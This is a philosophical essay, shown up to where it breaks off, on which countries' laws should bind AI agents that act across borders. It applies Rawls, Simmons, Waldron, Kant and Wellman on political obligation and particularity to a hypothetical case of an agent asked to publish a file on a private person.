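# Whose laws should bind an AI agent that acts in many countries at once?

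## The particularity problem, and why AI agents make it harder

Most people who think they have a duty to obey the law think they owe it to one country in particular. A Norwegian living in Oslo thinks Norwegian law binds her in a way that Danish law doesn't, and she would still think so if she came to believe Denmark was better governed. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether such a duty exists and where it could come from. One difficulty, called the particularity problem, is explaining why she would owe the duty to Norway and not equally to Denmark if it rests on something that many states share, such as being just.

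The problem seldom matters in daily life, because a person usually has one citizenship and one home and is in one place at a time, and these facts pick out a state. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, with little step-by-step direction. It has no citizenship or home. A company may build it in one country and run it on computers in another, while customers around the world use it in ways that affect people in still other countries. If such an agent ought to obey the law, it is not obvious which country's law it should obey.

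### Political obligation

A political obligation is a moral duty to obey the laws of one's state and support its institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) reports almost complete agreement that the duty includes obeying the law, but no agreement on what could create it. The idea that it also includes supporting institutions comes from A. John Simmons's influential *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He describes the duty as what a minimally good citizen owes, which might include doing one's share to defend the country even where no law requires it.

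A legal obligation is only what the law requires, which may differ from what is morally required. People living under a tyrant are legally obligated to pay the tyrant's taxes, but they do not necessarily do wrong by evading them. Klosko's *The Moral Obligation to Obey the Law* borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a gunman demands fifty dollars. The victim has a very strong reason to hand over the money, but no obligation to do so. If a legitimate state demands the same amount in tax, she may have just as little choice, but paying is also the right thing to do.

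Philosophers usually take the duty to be content-independent, meaning that the law's being the law is itself a reason to comply, whether or not the law is good. *Which State Should You Obey?*, a set of notes for a Pomona College philosophy course, gives an example to test whether people believe this. Researchers who work to clear innocent prisoners file papers and wait rather than try to break them out. They give weight to the state's procedures even when they are sure the result is wrong. A wicked enough command, or an abusive enough state, can still defeat this reason to comply.

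A general duty to obey would cover all the laws of a legal system, because they are its laws. On the rival view, piecemeal obligation, there are moral reasons to follow some laws in some cases, but no duty to obey all of them. Joseph Raz holds a view of this kind, and so in effect does Simmons, who rejects the general duty.

The word "political" is also ambiguous in a way that hardly matters for citizens at home but matters a good deal for AI agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a duty someone has as a citizen from a duty that falls on everyone under a state's jurisdiction, including foreigners. Theories that base the duty on membership can explain why citizens should obey but have trouble explaining why visitors should. Theories that base it on universal duties can explain why anyone should obey some legal system, but they struggle to explain why it should be this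 particular one. An AI agent is not a citizen of any state, so only the wider kind of duty could apply to it, and theories of that kind are the ones that face the particularity problem.

### Rawls's duty and Simmons's requirement

The oldest account of political obligation bases it on consent, which explains why a citizen must obey one particular state. If she has consented to obey Norway, her consent binds her to Norway and no other state, just as a promise to repay Anna is no reason to pay Bertil. But hardly anyone has consented. David Hume compared a person who "consents" by staying in the country of his birth to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave the captain's command only by jumping into the sea.

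John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), accepted that most people have done nothing that would count as taking on an obligation. He had earlier argued that citizens owe obedience as fair return for benefits, but he gave that up for a similar reason. Citizens would have to accept the benefits voluntarily, and it is hard to find a sense in which people accept a political system they grew up in. He turned instead to the natural duty of justice, which everyone has without having agreed to it. People must comply with and do their share in "just institutions when they exist and apply to us", and they must help to set up just arrangements where none exist, at least when the burden on themselves is small. The duty is attractive because it covers every resident of a just state.

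Whether this duty ties us to our own state in particular then depends on the words "apply to us". The Pomona College notes illustrate this with the United States and Canada. An American thinks she must obey the US government and not Canada's, even if Canada's is as good or better. But if the justice of institutions creates the duty, Canada's government qualifies too. Without the words "apply to us", she would owe it the same obedience she owes her own.

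Simmons turned this observation into a test for any theory of political obligation. He argued that such a theory should deal only in moral requirements that "bind an individual to one particular political community", and he called this the particularity requirement. A duty to support just governments fails it, since that duty ties a citizen in the same way to every just government. His sharpest example is a war in which you live under an unjust government that is fighting a just one. Under the principle, your political obligation would be to help the enemy, a country with which you may have no connection. Simmons allows that you might have a duty to oppose your own side, but he finds it absurd to call that your *political obligation*. A person can still owe obedience to more than one state under the particularity requirement. Someone who makes contracts with two governments has two obligations,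 which may conflict, but each is owed to a single state.

Simmons has two arguments against the natural reply that a just state's institutions apply to whoever is physically there. First, if presence were enough, all his political obligations would move to another just country when he went to stay with friends there for a month, and move back when he came home. Nobody believes that visitors owe a state everything its citizens do, such as military service. Second, even if living somewhere did matter morally, the duty would then rest on residence and not on the justice of the government. He later adds the case of a fur trapper in a province so remote that the state provides him with no police, defence or other help. The trapper is inside the border, but it seems wrong to say that this alone obliges him to fight in the state's wars.

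To work out what "apply" could mean, Simmons imagines an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, a just body that finds philosophers jobs, pays them benefits and requires only that they pay dues. It writes to him asking for money. The Institute applies to him in a weak sense, because he fits its description of a philosopher, but a letter from strangers does not create a duty to pay. In a second version, all philosophers live on a reservation where the Institute enforces rules, such as a ban on plagiarism, and he has grown up there. The Institute now applies to him territorially, but Simmons thinks he still has no duty, since he did not choose where he was born. In a third version, he has agreed to the rules, held office or knowingly accepted substantial benefits, and only then does the Institute apply to him strongly enough to create a duty.

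Rawls therefore faces a dilemma. If "apply" is meant in the strong sense, the natural duty binds only people who have already bound themselves by their own acts, so it adds nothing to consent and fair play. If "apply" is meant territorially, the duty covers everyone in the territory, but Simmons sees no reason why it should oblige them. That leaves Rawls with a duty to support and help create just institutions wherever they are, but no duty to comply with any particular one.

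How much this proves depends on the reservation in Gary. It will not persuade readers who think that growing up under just, working, enforced rules does give one a reason to follow them, and Jeremy Waldron tries to defend their view by arguing that some principles of justice have a limited range. Still, Klosko reports that philosophers widely regard particularity as a severe obstacle for natural-duty theories. Walton (2022), in *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice*, would rather drop the requirement. Simmons rests it on the common belief that citizens have a special bond with their own state. Yet he distrusts the equally common belief in a duty to obey, partly because rulers benefit from teaching it, and they benefit from teaching the special bond too. This objection seems fair, but it shows only that Simmons needs a better argument for building the special bond into the test, not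 that the belief in it is false.

### Law-following AI

The particularity problem matters in practice for AI because of a proposal by four legal scholars. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when ordered to take them by their principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf they act. The paper calls such agents "law-following AIs", and calls agents that will do anything their principal wants, legal or not, "AI henchmen".

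O'Keefe and colleagues worry most that a government agency staffed by AI henchmen could carry out unlawful orders that human officials might balk at. Suing afterwards would often be useless, because immunity doctrines protect both officials and the state, but a limit built into the agent does not depend on a lawsuit. Earlier writers had mostly imagined programmers translating a handful of rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think that is unnecessary, since current models can already read statutes and cases in ordinary language, and agents can look up the law, keep track of changes in it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

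They close with ten questions that someone would have to answer before writing such a policy. One is which laws an agent should have to follow, which they discuss in terms of seriousness. They say it matters far more that an agent refrains from murder, or respects the Constitution when it acts for the government, than that it refrains from jaywalking, and that requiring it to obey literally every law might be too burdensome. They add that agents will probably need new laws of their own. Other questions include how sure an agent must be that an act is illegal before it refuses, how strictly it should comply, and who should enforce these requirements. None of the ten questions is about which country's laws apply.

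The most likely explanation is that many of the examples involve agents working for the United States government, and one of the ten questions is about the American president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. It is clear which country's law governs an agent working in a federal agency in Washington. The closest item on the list is the suggestion that an agent might predict how a court would rule, as American federal courts do when they apply a state's law and have to predict what its highest court would say. But a federal judge has to know which state's law applies before she can make that prediction, and an agent with users in ninety countries would first need to know which country's law applies.

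*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) raises the question of which country's laws an AI agent should follow. It mentions several possible bases for deciding, ranging from the location of the servers to the location of the people affected.

### Three senses of "bind"

The question of whose laws should bind an AI agent can mean three things, and people who argue about it can easily be answering different questions.

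The question may be about legal duties. A state can impose a legal duty on the agent itself, so that a court could find that the agent, and not only the company behind it, had broken the law. Particularity is easy to explain in this sense, because a legislature decides how far its own law reaches. One state may declare that its privacy statute covers every agent whose actions affect its residents, another may legislate for every agent that a local company has built, and a single agent can fall under both. These legal duties exist whether or not the states that impose them are just.

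It may instead be a moral question about whether the agent itself would do wrong by breaking the law. That presupposes an agent capable of doing wrong, and many people doubt that an AI system is. O'Keefe and colleagues argue for putting legal duties on AI agents without assuming this, requiring only that an agent can reason about the law and change its behaviour accordingly. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, they say, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to. This is a good argument for imposing a legal duty on such a knife, but it leaves open whether the knife would have any moral duty. The particularity problem, as Simmons and Rawls's other readers discuss it, concerns moral duties.

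Or the question may be about a design target. A developer can train an agent to stay within some body of law whether or not the agent has duties of any kind, just as a carmaker can fit a speed limiter to a car that has no legal duties. Developers already do something like this. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, required the models to comply with "applicable laws". The word "applicable" needs the same explanation here as "apply" does in Rawls's formula.

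People choose which laws an AI agent is designed to follow, and they can choose well or badly. So the moral question remains, but it now applies to the developer or to whoever regulates the developer. If everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, then engineers have it too, which gives them a reason to build agents that comply with just states' laws. They still have to decide which just states. Theories of political obligation therefore matter even to someone who is certain that AI systems have no moral duties. The theories supply reasons for designing an agent to follow one body of law rather than another, though the reasons may need some reworking because they were made for people.

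### Actual duties and imagined humans

A difficulty arises even before we choose which country's laws should bind an AI agent. O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that existing law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. There is therefore currently no law for an AI agent to follow or break, just as there is none for a cow or a rock.

He considers two solutions. One is to change the law so that agents have actual legal duties. In *Law-Following AI*, he and his co-authors call such an entity a "legal actor": it can take actions that the law treats as its own, and it has duties, but it need not have rights. They acknowledge that the main historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and that nobody should use slave codes as a model. The other solution is to leave the law unchanged and use a fiction, under which an agent "violates"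 the law when it does something that would have been illegal if a human had done it.

The fiction is appealing because it needs no new legal category and is probably what people already mean when they say that a chatbot infringed somebody's copyright. Lawyers reason similarly when they ask what the legal position of a king whom no court can try would be if he had no immunity. Legislators use the idea too. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that California's and New York's statutes on frontier AI both refer to conduct by a model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, likewise referred to the duties of "similarly situated persons".

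O'Keefe nevertheless prefers real duties in at least some cases. His strongest reason is that agents will do things no human can do. An agent may copy itself and hand tasks to the copies, deal with hundreds of people at once, or erase its own memory, so it may make no sense for a jury to ask whether a human would have broken the law by doing the same. The fiction also doesn't work for laws written only for AI agents, because no human could violate them. And under the doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, the employee must have committed a wrong, which an entity without duties cannot do.

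O'Keefe's list should also include location. Whether a human would have broken the law depends on where the human is. This hardly matters for the crimes in the two American statutes, because murder and theft are crimes practically everywhere, but it does matter for acts on which decent countries' laws differ. The European draft's phrase "similarly situated" does not help locate the human, because the agent runs in one country while taking instructions from another, and no person is in that situation.

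Giving agents real duties changes the problem but doesn't solve it. The fiction doesn't specify where an agent is located. A state that legislates for agents has to define which ones its law covers, but each legislature will do this in its own way, so the same agent may be given several locations.

### The four-state case

The rest of the argument uses one example. A company in state A has built an AI agent that runs on servers in state B. A user in state C tells it to compile a file on a private person who lives in state D and publish it online. This is lawful in A and C, requires a licence in B, and is a crime in D.

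The example assumes that all four states are reasonably just, so the agent can't resolve the conflict by dismissing one state's law as unjust. It could perhaps do so if D were a dictatorship that used its privacy law to shield officials, or if C let anyone hound anyone. Here, the states differ only in how they weigh privacy against free publication, as decent countries do. A and C permit publication, but no state requires it.

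Applied to this case, the fiction gives different results depending on where the imagined human is, even though her actions are the same. At the user's desk in C or the developer's office in A, she has done nothing illegal. In the server hall in B, she needs a licence. Where the subject of the file lives, she has committed a crime. The test can't give a verdict until somebody decides where she is, which is exactly what the parties would be arguing about.

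A human researcher whom the user hired to do the job by hand would live in C, be a citizen of C and work at a desk in C. D might still want to prosecute her, and she might have good moral reasons to leave D's resident alone, but she would know which law was her own and which was foreign. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority* (2002), distinguishes three claims that states make: a claim to obedience from those within their jurisdiction, a claim that outsiders not interfere with their governing, and a claim to control a territory. It is normally clear which of these a state is making on the researcher, but it is not clear with the agent. B certainly controls the ground on which the servers stand, but nothing in the example settles whether the agent is within B's jurisdiction or only the machines and their owner are.

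The familiar grounds of political obligation do no better. The agent has not consented to the authority of any of the four states. A developer could train it to announce that it consents to B, but one of Klosko's conditions for valid consent is that the person has a reasonable way of refusing, and a declaration produced by training does not meet it. B's police and power grid keep the servers running, but the benefit goes to the servers' owner. The agent did not grow up in any of these countries and belongs to none of their peoples. Physical presence is an unstable ground because the operator can move the computation from B to a data centre elsewhere during the task. The agent's obligations could then transfer to another state between writing the file and posting it, and Simmons already thought it wildly implausible that a person's should do so during a month's holiday.

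That leaves justice, but all four states are just. Without some account of which just institutions apply to the agent, a duty to comply with them gives it as much reason to follow the law of D, which forbids publication, as the law of C, which allows it.

AI agents make the particularity problem easier in one respect. Simmons defends the particularity requirement by appeal to citizenship, arguing that a theory that tied people equally to every just state would lose the connection between what they owe and where they belong. But an AI agent doesn't belong anywhere, and hardly anyone is already firmly convinced that it owes more to A than to D. Citizens would have to give up something they believe to follow Walton's advice and drop the requirement, but dropping it for agents means giving up very little. A theory that gives an agent duties towards four states at once is not absurd on its face,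 though it would be if applied to the Norwegian in Oslo.

But dropping the requirement does not settle what the agent should do with the file. When philosophers discuss the Norwegian, they already know the answer is Norway and are looking for the reason. There is no agreed answer for the agent, so a theory that people have only used to explain a known answer must now be used to find one.

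## The view that an agent owes obedience where institutions apply to it

Rawls's natural duty binds people to just institutions that "apply" to them, and Simmons argued that no reading of "apply" both picks out one state and creates a duty. The fullest reply is *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993), in which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron tries to explain what makes an institution apply to someone without relying on consent or accepted benefits. If he succeeds, an AI agent might owe obedience to whichever just institutions apply to it, and people could identify those institutions by asking what they are for.

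Waldron starts from an objection by Ronald Dworkin, who wrote in 1986 that a duty to support just institutions does not show why Britons have a special duty to support Britain's. Waldron restates it with a deliberately simple example, New Zealand and France. Neither country is grossly unjust, they are far apart, and New Zealand's courts seldom have to rule on the rights of people living in France. An AI agent with users everywhere, however, will produce cross-border cases every day.

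### What everyone owes to foreign courts

Waldron accepts that everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions, including those of other countries. He argues for this from the case of the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French military agents bombed in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing an activist. The bombing would have been wrong even if New Zealand had had no courts, but Waldron is more interested in what French officials did afterwards. They were unhelpful to the New Zealand police, many people believe they urged the agents to lie in court, and France persuaded Britain and the United States to put economic pressure on New Zealand to release the agents. The officials in Paris had never agreed to respect New Zealand's courts and had probably gained nothing from them, so neither consent nor fair play explains why obstructing them was wrong. As a second example, Waldron imagines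 a rich playboy who bribes a foreign country's judges for fun.

Tunick (1998), in *The Scope of Our Natural Duties*, doubts that the examples prove this much. The French officials could reply that they were defending France's right to test nuclear weapons, and the natural duty of justice gives no way to decide whether they were right. The playboy clearly acts wrongly, but if his bribe frees a murderous drug dealer, the ordinary rule against causing avoidable harm already explains why. Tunick also points out that both examples support only a duty not to obstruct, which is much less than a duty to comply. Waldron can accept that last point, because his answer to Dworkin requires that foreigners owe a state less than its residents do.

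### Insiders and outsiders

To explain the difference, Waldron imagines a father, Hobbes, who has five children and one cake and announces that everyone gets an equal slice. Calvin, a neighbour's child watching over the fence, points out that "everyone" includes him. Hobbes answers that he meant each of *his* children. Calvin could complain that this is arbitrary, and sometimes that would be fair, but not if the children on his side of the fence have just had their own cake. Waldron calls such a principle range-limited, meaning that it covers justice among a certain set of people and is not meant to settle anyone else's claims.

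A limit drawn at a country's borders is harder to justify. Waldron admits he is uneasy about arguing for better treatment of poor New Zealanders while ignoring Bangladeshis, most of whom are much poorer. Any argument for the limit must take the Bangladeshis into account. He offers one from Immanuel Kant, which is that neighbours who would otherwise fight over the same land and goods need a fair settlement soon and cannot wait for the whole world to agree on one.

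Principles need institutions to administer them. Suppose justice requires Anna and Bertil to share a fund equally, and an office oversees the sharing. Neither of them may take more than half. If they disagree about what counts as half, they must accept the office's ruling, although they may ignore a passer-by's opinion. Nobody, including the passer-by, may sabotage the office's work. Anna and Bertil are insiders, while the passer-by is an outsider because the ban on sabotage is the only one of these demands that applies to her. If she disrupts the division out of mischief and Anna ends up with too little, she has not taken more than her share, because she was not entitled to a share. She has still acted wrongly, because she has caused an injustice between Anna and Bertil.

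Someone is an insider to an institution if part of its point is to do justice to at least one of her claims, among the others it deals with. New Zealand's tax and welfare offices exist partly to work out what New Zealand's residents should pay and receive, not what people in France should. For Waldron, this is what it means for New Zealand's institutions to apply to a New Zealander.

Dworkin rejected the simpler reply that Britons merely have more opportunities to help British institutions, because it misses how close the tie is. Waldron agrees. On his account, a Frenchman with endless opportunities to help New Zealand's courts would still be an outsider to them. Waldron concedes that his account leaves out patriotism. He had lived in the United States for years and still felt a fierce loyalty to New Zealand. That loyalty had nothing to do with whose claims New Zealand's institutions were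 settling.

### Why one institution and not its rival

The argument so far shows what an institution would demand of insiders and outsiders if it were entitled to demand anything. A group is not entitled to obedience merely because it has a just plan. Waldron adds that the institution must be effective, since nobody has a natural duty to support a lost cause such as a powerless government in exile. It must also be legitimate, by which he means that there is a good reason to recognise it, and not a rival, as the one that does justice in the territory.

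He gives several reasons for having only one. Rival enforcers would fight, and in a more organised way than individuals. Some questions, such as which side of the road to drive on, need a single answer even though several would be equally just. And the justice of one rule often depends on the others around it. For example, nobody can tell whether a tax is fair without knowing how the country arranges property, schools and welfare. This last reason is a problem for an AI agent that picks its rules country by country. If it took its rules on publishing from C and its rules on correcting errors from D, the combination might be less fair than either country's own rules.

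Usually it is obvious which organisation to recognise, because one state is dominant and unchallenged. Where there are serious contenders, Waldron would look at which is more powerful or has more popular support. His example is Northern Ireland, where at the time the IRA enforced its own rules in some Catholic areas alongside the British state. For him, popular support differs from consent because it only identifies the institution. The natural duty then binds everyone in the territory, including those who voted against the institution. Popular support also determines which institutions in New Zealand a Frenchman must not undermine, although nobody asked for his consent.

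The natural duty rests on the claim that people must pursue justice. If they cannot do so without institutions, they must help to set up and sustain them, even if they never promised to.

Tunick thinks this makes the duty too broad. When he wrote, Georgia had a law against consensual homosexual sodomy. On this view, if Georgia was reasonably just on the whole, a visiting New Zealander had a natural duty to obey that law, which many people would find hard to believe. Tunick suggests limiting the duty to laws whose breach would tend to produce violence and disorder. This limit fits Waldron's reasons for wanting institutions, but it would greatly narrow the duty, which would then hardly cover an offence against privacy like the one in state D.

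### Waldron's answer to the Institute

Simmons imagines an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers that writes to him, unprompted, to ask for dues. He meant the example to show that no organisation can acquire authority over people by announcing that its rules cover them. "People cannot simply force institutions on me, no matter how just," he wrote. Waldron replies that "just" is ambiguous here. The Institute is just in how it operates, because it divides benefits and burdens fairly among philosophers. But an institution can also be just in the sense that it does something justice requires, and justice does not require anyone to find jobs for philosophers. Simmons can therefore ignore the request without acting unjustly.

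Waldron then supposes that the people in Montana who founded the Institute had instead set up an organisation to help the homeless. He also supposes that justice entitles the homeless to much more than the state gives them, that the organisation is effective, and that nobody else is tackling the problem. In that case, he says, we might have to send the cheque as soon as we heard about the organisation. He admits that this conclusion is uncomfortable, but he suspects that much of the discomfort comes from bad faith about what we owe the homeless.

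This seems a good answer to the letter, but it doesn't settle who draws the range. Pomona College's *Obey the Just States?*, another set of notes from the course on political obligation, objects that the argument looks circular. "One person, one vote" is a principle limited to citizens, but the state decides who is a citizen. The state makes the rule, appoints itself to administer it and tells people to comply, much as the Institute did. Waldron can partly reply that if Kant is right that neighbours need some fair settlement of their disputes, that need exists before any state does. But this does not explain why the settlement should stop at the present border. A Norwegian farmer who lives near Sweden may have more disputes with Swedes than with anyone in Oslo.

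### Living side by side

Kant begins with people who have no common law, a condition philosophers call the state of nature. Even if they are all good-natured, they will disagree about what belongs to whom. Each has as much right as the others to act on her own judgment, so nobody can be secure against violence. They can become secure only by accepting a common authority that settles disputes, so Kant holds that when you "cannot avoid living side by side with all others", you must join them under shared laws, whether or not you want to. Waldron uses "territory" to mean any area where people must settle their conflicts to have a stable system for using resources. He adds that the settlement is provisional and that the legal framework has to widen as people's dealings spread.

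*Political obligation as a moral necessity*, a Leiden doctoral thesis (Luo, 2018), examines whether this argument meets the particularity requirement and compares states with cinemas. A cinema may forbid people to bring their own food, but the rule binds only those who buy a ticket. People can stay out of cinemas but cannot avoid having neighbours, so their duty to live under common laws does not depend on anything like buying a ticket. Luo thinks this duty is particular from the start, because people owe it to those they cannot avoid dealing with and not to humanity at large.

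Luo also argues that Simmons demands too much. In its strong form, the particularity requirement says that a theory must explain the tie to one state through citizenship. Luo objects that someone may live in a country for most of her life without becoming a citizen, and it would be strange to conclude that only the laws of the country she left can bind her. In its weak form, the requirement is only that a theory explain why a person must obey the law of her own state, whatever makes that state hers. Luo thinks that even a theory that failed this weaker test could still establish the duty. If Adam steals Bob's wallet, he must return it to Bob. The general duty is to return property to its owner, and the theft is just the fact that makes Adam owe the wallet to Bob. Similarly, everyone must obey the law of her own reasonably just country, so if Chuck's country is the United States, he must obey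 American law.

The view that an agent owes obedience where institutions apply to it is persuasive for people, because it is usually easy to identify the country whose institutions apply to them. There is no agreed answer to which country is an AI agent's, and the theory has to supply one. Until it does, the duty to obey gives an agent little guidance, just as a duty to return wallets gives little guidance to someone holding a wallet whose owner nobody can identify.

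Simmons has two objections to using nearness to fill the gap. First, he thinks that even if the Institute had its own territory, a child born there among the philosophers would owe it nothing. Second, in *Democratic Authority and the Boundary Problem* (2013), he raises the difficulty of drawing the boundaries between states' authority where we would intuitively expect them. Luo illustrates this with Yanbian, on the Chinese side of the border with North Korea, where many Chinese citizens are ethnically Korean, speak Korean and do business with Koreans. They live much closer to North Koreans than to people in Hainan, in the far south of China, but they should obey Chinese law. Simmons also asks whether "near enough" means ten miles, fifty miles or the other side of a mountain.

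Luo answers that nearness should be understood as a legal relationship rather than a distance. Suppose an American fences off land near the Mexican border and refuses to pay property tax. She wrongs a taxpayer in Hawaii, who shares her legal system, but does no harm to a Mexican who lives a few miles away. Citizenship connects a Dutch traveller in the United States to the Netherlands, and her presence connects her to the United States, so the laws of both countries bind her. Luo concludes that Kant's argument, read this way, meets the weak form of the requirement. On the child among the philosophers, Luo replies that people can live morally without an institute for philosophers but not without political institutions.

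The legal reading describes the situation of most people well, since they are born into states that settled their jurisdictions long ago. It does not provide the justification for borders that Simmons wanted, and for AI agents it is circular. An agent's legal relationships are supposed to determine which state's law applies to it, but those relationships depend on which state's law applies. We could avoid the circularity by counting every state that claims jurisdiction over the agent, but in the four-state case that could mean all four, and each legislature would decide for itself whether the agent was its neighbour.

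### Wellman's duty of rescue

Christopher Wellman bases the duty to obey on rescue instead of justice. In his example, Amy has a seizure and will survive only if Beth drives her to hospital at once. The only car nearby belongs to Cathy, who is away. Most people think Beth may take the car without asking, and that Cathy would have been wrong to refuse it. Wellman argues that states may likewise coerce people, because life without a state is dangerous, only a state can remove the danger, and it can do so without burdening anyone unreasonably. He calls this a samaritan account because citizens obey to protect other people, not in return for benefits to themselves.

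One person's tax evasion will not make Norway lawless, so Wellman must also explain why each individual has to obey. He argues that fairness requires every citizen to do her share in rescuing others from lawlessness. His answer to the particularity problem is that lawlessness is a coordination problem, which a country can solve only if nearly everyone there follows the same rules. The Norwegian therefore has to do her share by obeying Norwegian law, and may not help strangers in some other way instead.

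But a duty of rescue favours whoever is in the greatest danger. Norway can keep order only in Norway, but it can fight hunger and disease almost anywhere. Once it is stable, its spare money would usually save more lives abroad than at home. A Norwegian who is sure that the state can manage without her taxes might even have reason to withhold them and send the money to a famine. If Wellman says that fairness forbids this, then fairness, not rescue, seems to oblige her to obey. Maltais, in *Political obligations in a sea of tyranny and crushing poverty* (2014), reports that critics take such results to show that natural duties cannot justify the obligations citizens share. He agrees that the theory directs resources to needy outsiders but thinks this counts in its favour. He would weaken the particularity requirement and make citizens' obligations to each other depend on their country making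 some meaningful effort to help outsiders.

An AI agent has no fellow citizens to favour, so a duty to rescue people abroad poses no problem for it. But Wellman's way of picking out one state does not work for an agent. The Norwegian's obedience supports public order mainly in Norway, whereas an agent's obedience could support order in every country where it acts. If the duty depends on need, the agent should take the greatest care with the laws of whichever country is closest to collapse, even if that country has no connection to its developer, servers or user. In the four-state case, no country is close to collapse and publishing one file will not endanger public order, so the duty of rescue does not determine whose laws the agent should follow.

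Wellman's argument might apply to the design of the agent. He needs to appeal to fairness because a single person's disobedience makes no difference, but a developer who decides how an agent treats privacy law decides it for every copy at once. A hundred thousand copies that ignored D's law could make it unenforceable, and then the developer's choice would matter to D's legal order even without the appeal to fairness.

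### An agent with no claims of its own

The human researcher from the four-state case, who lives and works in C, is plainly an insider in C. The AI agent's status is much less clear. On Waldron's definition, an insider is someone whose claims the institution exists partly to treat justly. If the agent has no interests that justice must protect, it has no such claims and is an outsider in all four states. But Waldron also counts people as within the range of a *principle* if it is meant to govern their conduct, whether or not it deals with their claims. By that definition, the agent is an insider in every state that means its rules to govern what agents do, which might be all four. For people, the two definitions nearly always agree, because a state that regulates someone's conduct usually has to consider her claims as well.

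In a footnote, Waldron discusses a French company that is temporarily doing business in New Zealand. Countries have rules, known as the conflict of laws, for deciding which court should hear a dispute involving such a company, and he thinks these rules may be somewhat arbitrary without being unjustified. If a New Zealand court hears the dispute and decides it justly, the company must accept the decision as a New Zealander would have to. An outsider can therefore count as an insider for a single dispute. This suits an AI agent much better than lifelong membership does, but Waldron leaves the choice of court to the conflict of laws and offers no test of his own.

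Even if the agent is an outsider everywhere, it must not undermine any of the four states' institutions. It would clearly break this duty if it kept reposting the file on new sites after a court in D had ordered it taken down, or if it destroyed records that B's licensing inspectors had asked to see. In the first case, it would be obstructing the court much as the French officials obstructed the New Zealand police.

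It is harder to say whether the agent may post the file in the first place. Publishing it deprives one resident of a protection that D's privacy law gives to all of them, much as the mischievous passer-by left Anna with less than her half. On that view, even an outsider must not publish it. But then outsiders would have to respect almost everything that D's law gives its residents, which would leave little of the difference between insiders and outsiders that was supposed to answer Dworkin. If outsiders must only let D's courts and police do their work, the duty doesn't settle whether the agent may post the file, because one file does not stop them from working. Tunick also argues that some acts are wrong whatever the law says. If the file exposes the man in D to stalkers, the agent's developer has a strong reason to prevent its publication, and would have the same reason if D had no privacy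 law.

### Proximity as physical location

Kant's argument could give a clearer answer if we knew who the agent's neighbours were. The simplest suggestion is that they are the people who live near the hardware. The servers are in B, so B's law would apply, and the agent could publish the file only with a licence.

The reading makes sense for some disputes. A data centre and the nearby town may need the same electricity and water. They cannot avoid each other, so they need a common rule about who gets how much, and B's law is the obvious place to find one. But nobody in B need have any stake in the file. The person it is most likely to harm is the man it describes, who lives in D, too far from the servers to count as a neighbour. If B's law applies to the file because the servers are in B, it applies for a reason that has nothing to do with the dispute.

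Applying the law of the place where the computation runs also lets the operator choose the law. People can move to another country too, but they then have to live there and depend on its police, schools and courts. A company that moves an agent's computation to a country without privacy laws changes almost nothing about what the agent does or whom it affects. And if the computation runs in two countries at once, its location doesn't settle which law applies when their laws differ.

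### Proximity as interaction

Alternatively, living nearby may have mattered only because of what usually came with it, as Robert Goodin argues in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024). People who live close together tend to deal with each other more often, over a wider range of matters, with deeper effects and with more certainty that they will meet again. Goodin thinks these features gave people a good reason to share a government, and that nearness has become a less reliable sign of them as people affect each other at greater distances. He is writing about who should be allowed to vote, and does not say whose law a person or an AI agent must obey. But his account fits Kant's argument well, since Kant was worried about conflict, not distance. On this reading, the agent's neighbours are the people with whom it regularly interacts in ways that could wrong them.

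On this view, different laws should govern different parts of the agent's work. The agent deals with the user in C directly, perhaps every day, and could wrong her by leaking her passwords or lying to her, so C's law should govern how it treats her. The man in D never asked for the agent's attention, but publication would expose him, so D's law should govern what the agent does with facts about him. B's claim is weak unless the licence protects somebody in B. The agent should therefore not publish the file, with or without a licence. The user loses an opportunity that C's law allows, but the agent breaks no law by refusing.

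This reading improves on physical location because it counts the man in D, but the word "regularly" causes a problem. Kant's argument is about people who will keep coming into contact, and a single contact hardly creates a need for common laws. If the agent has never affected anyone in D before, it may not count as D's neighbour, and then the reading doesn't settle the case. If we count everything that all copies of the agent do for all their users, the agent probably interacts regularly with people in almost every country. That comes close to the view that every just legal system has a claim on every agent. Kant and Goodin didn't have to decide whether to count by task, by copy or by model, because a person has no copies.

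Kant's conclusion also does not establish the verdict for D. He argues that people who cannot avoid each other should set up a *common* legal order. The user in C and the man in D each have a state, but they may have no court or legislature in common. Strictly, then, the argument gives them, and the company that connects them, a reason to help create shared rules, as does the other half of Rawls's duty. Goodin similarly proposes a higher level of government with limited powers, in which people affected across borders would all have a vote. Until shared rules exist, Kant's argument does not show that one side must live by the other's law.

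One might still favour D in the meantime because the man there cannot avoid the agent, while the developer can easily avoid him by building the agent to decline such requests or to leave people in D alone. This is a sensible reason to put the burden on the developer, but it treats the developer more like someone buying a ticket to Luo's cinema than someone born among neighbours. D's law would then bind because the developer chose to let its agent affect people in D. This is close to Simmons's view that institutions apply to us strongly enough to create a duty only when we have done something to bring ourselves under them.

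## The view that every just legal system has a claim on every agent

Waldron's theory needs some fact that makes one state's institutions the agent's own, and there may be no such fact for an AI agent. Perhaps we shouldn't look for one. Walton would drop the particularity requirement, and other philosophers have argued that natural-duty theories can do without it, at least in its usual form. If they are right, everyone may owe something to every just legal system, and we only have to settle how much. This view is attractive for AI agents because it doesn't require them to have a country.

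### Markie's argument and its foreign twin

In *Political Obligation and the Particularity Problem* (2009), P. J. Markie tried to show that a natural duty can tie us to our own state. In a short reply with the same title, Steinhoff (2014) argues that Markie avoided the problem only by aiming at something much weaker than political obligation.

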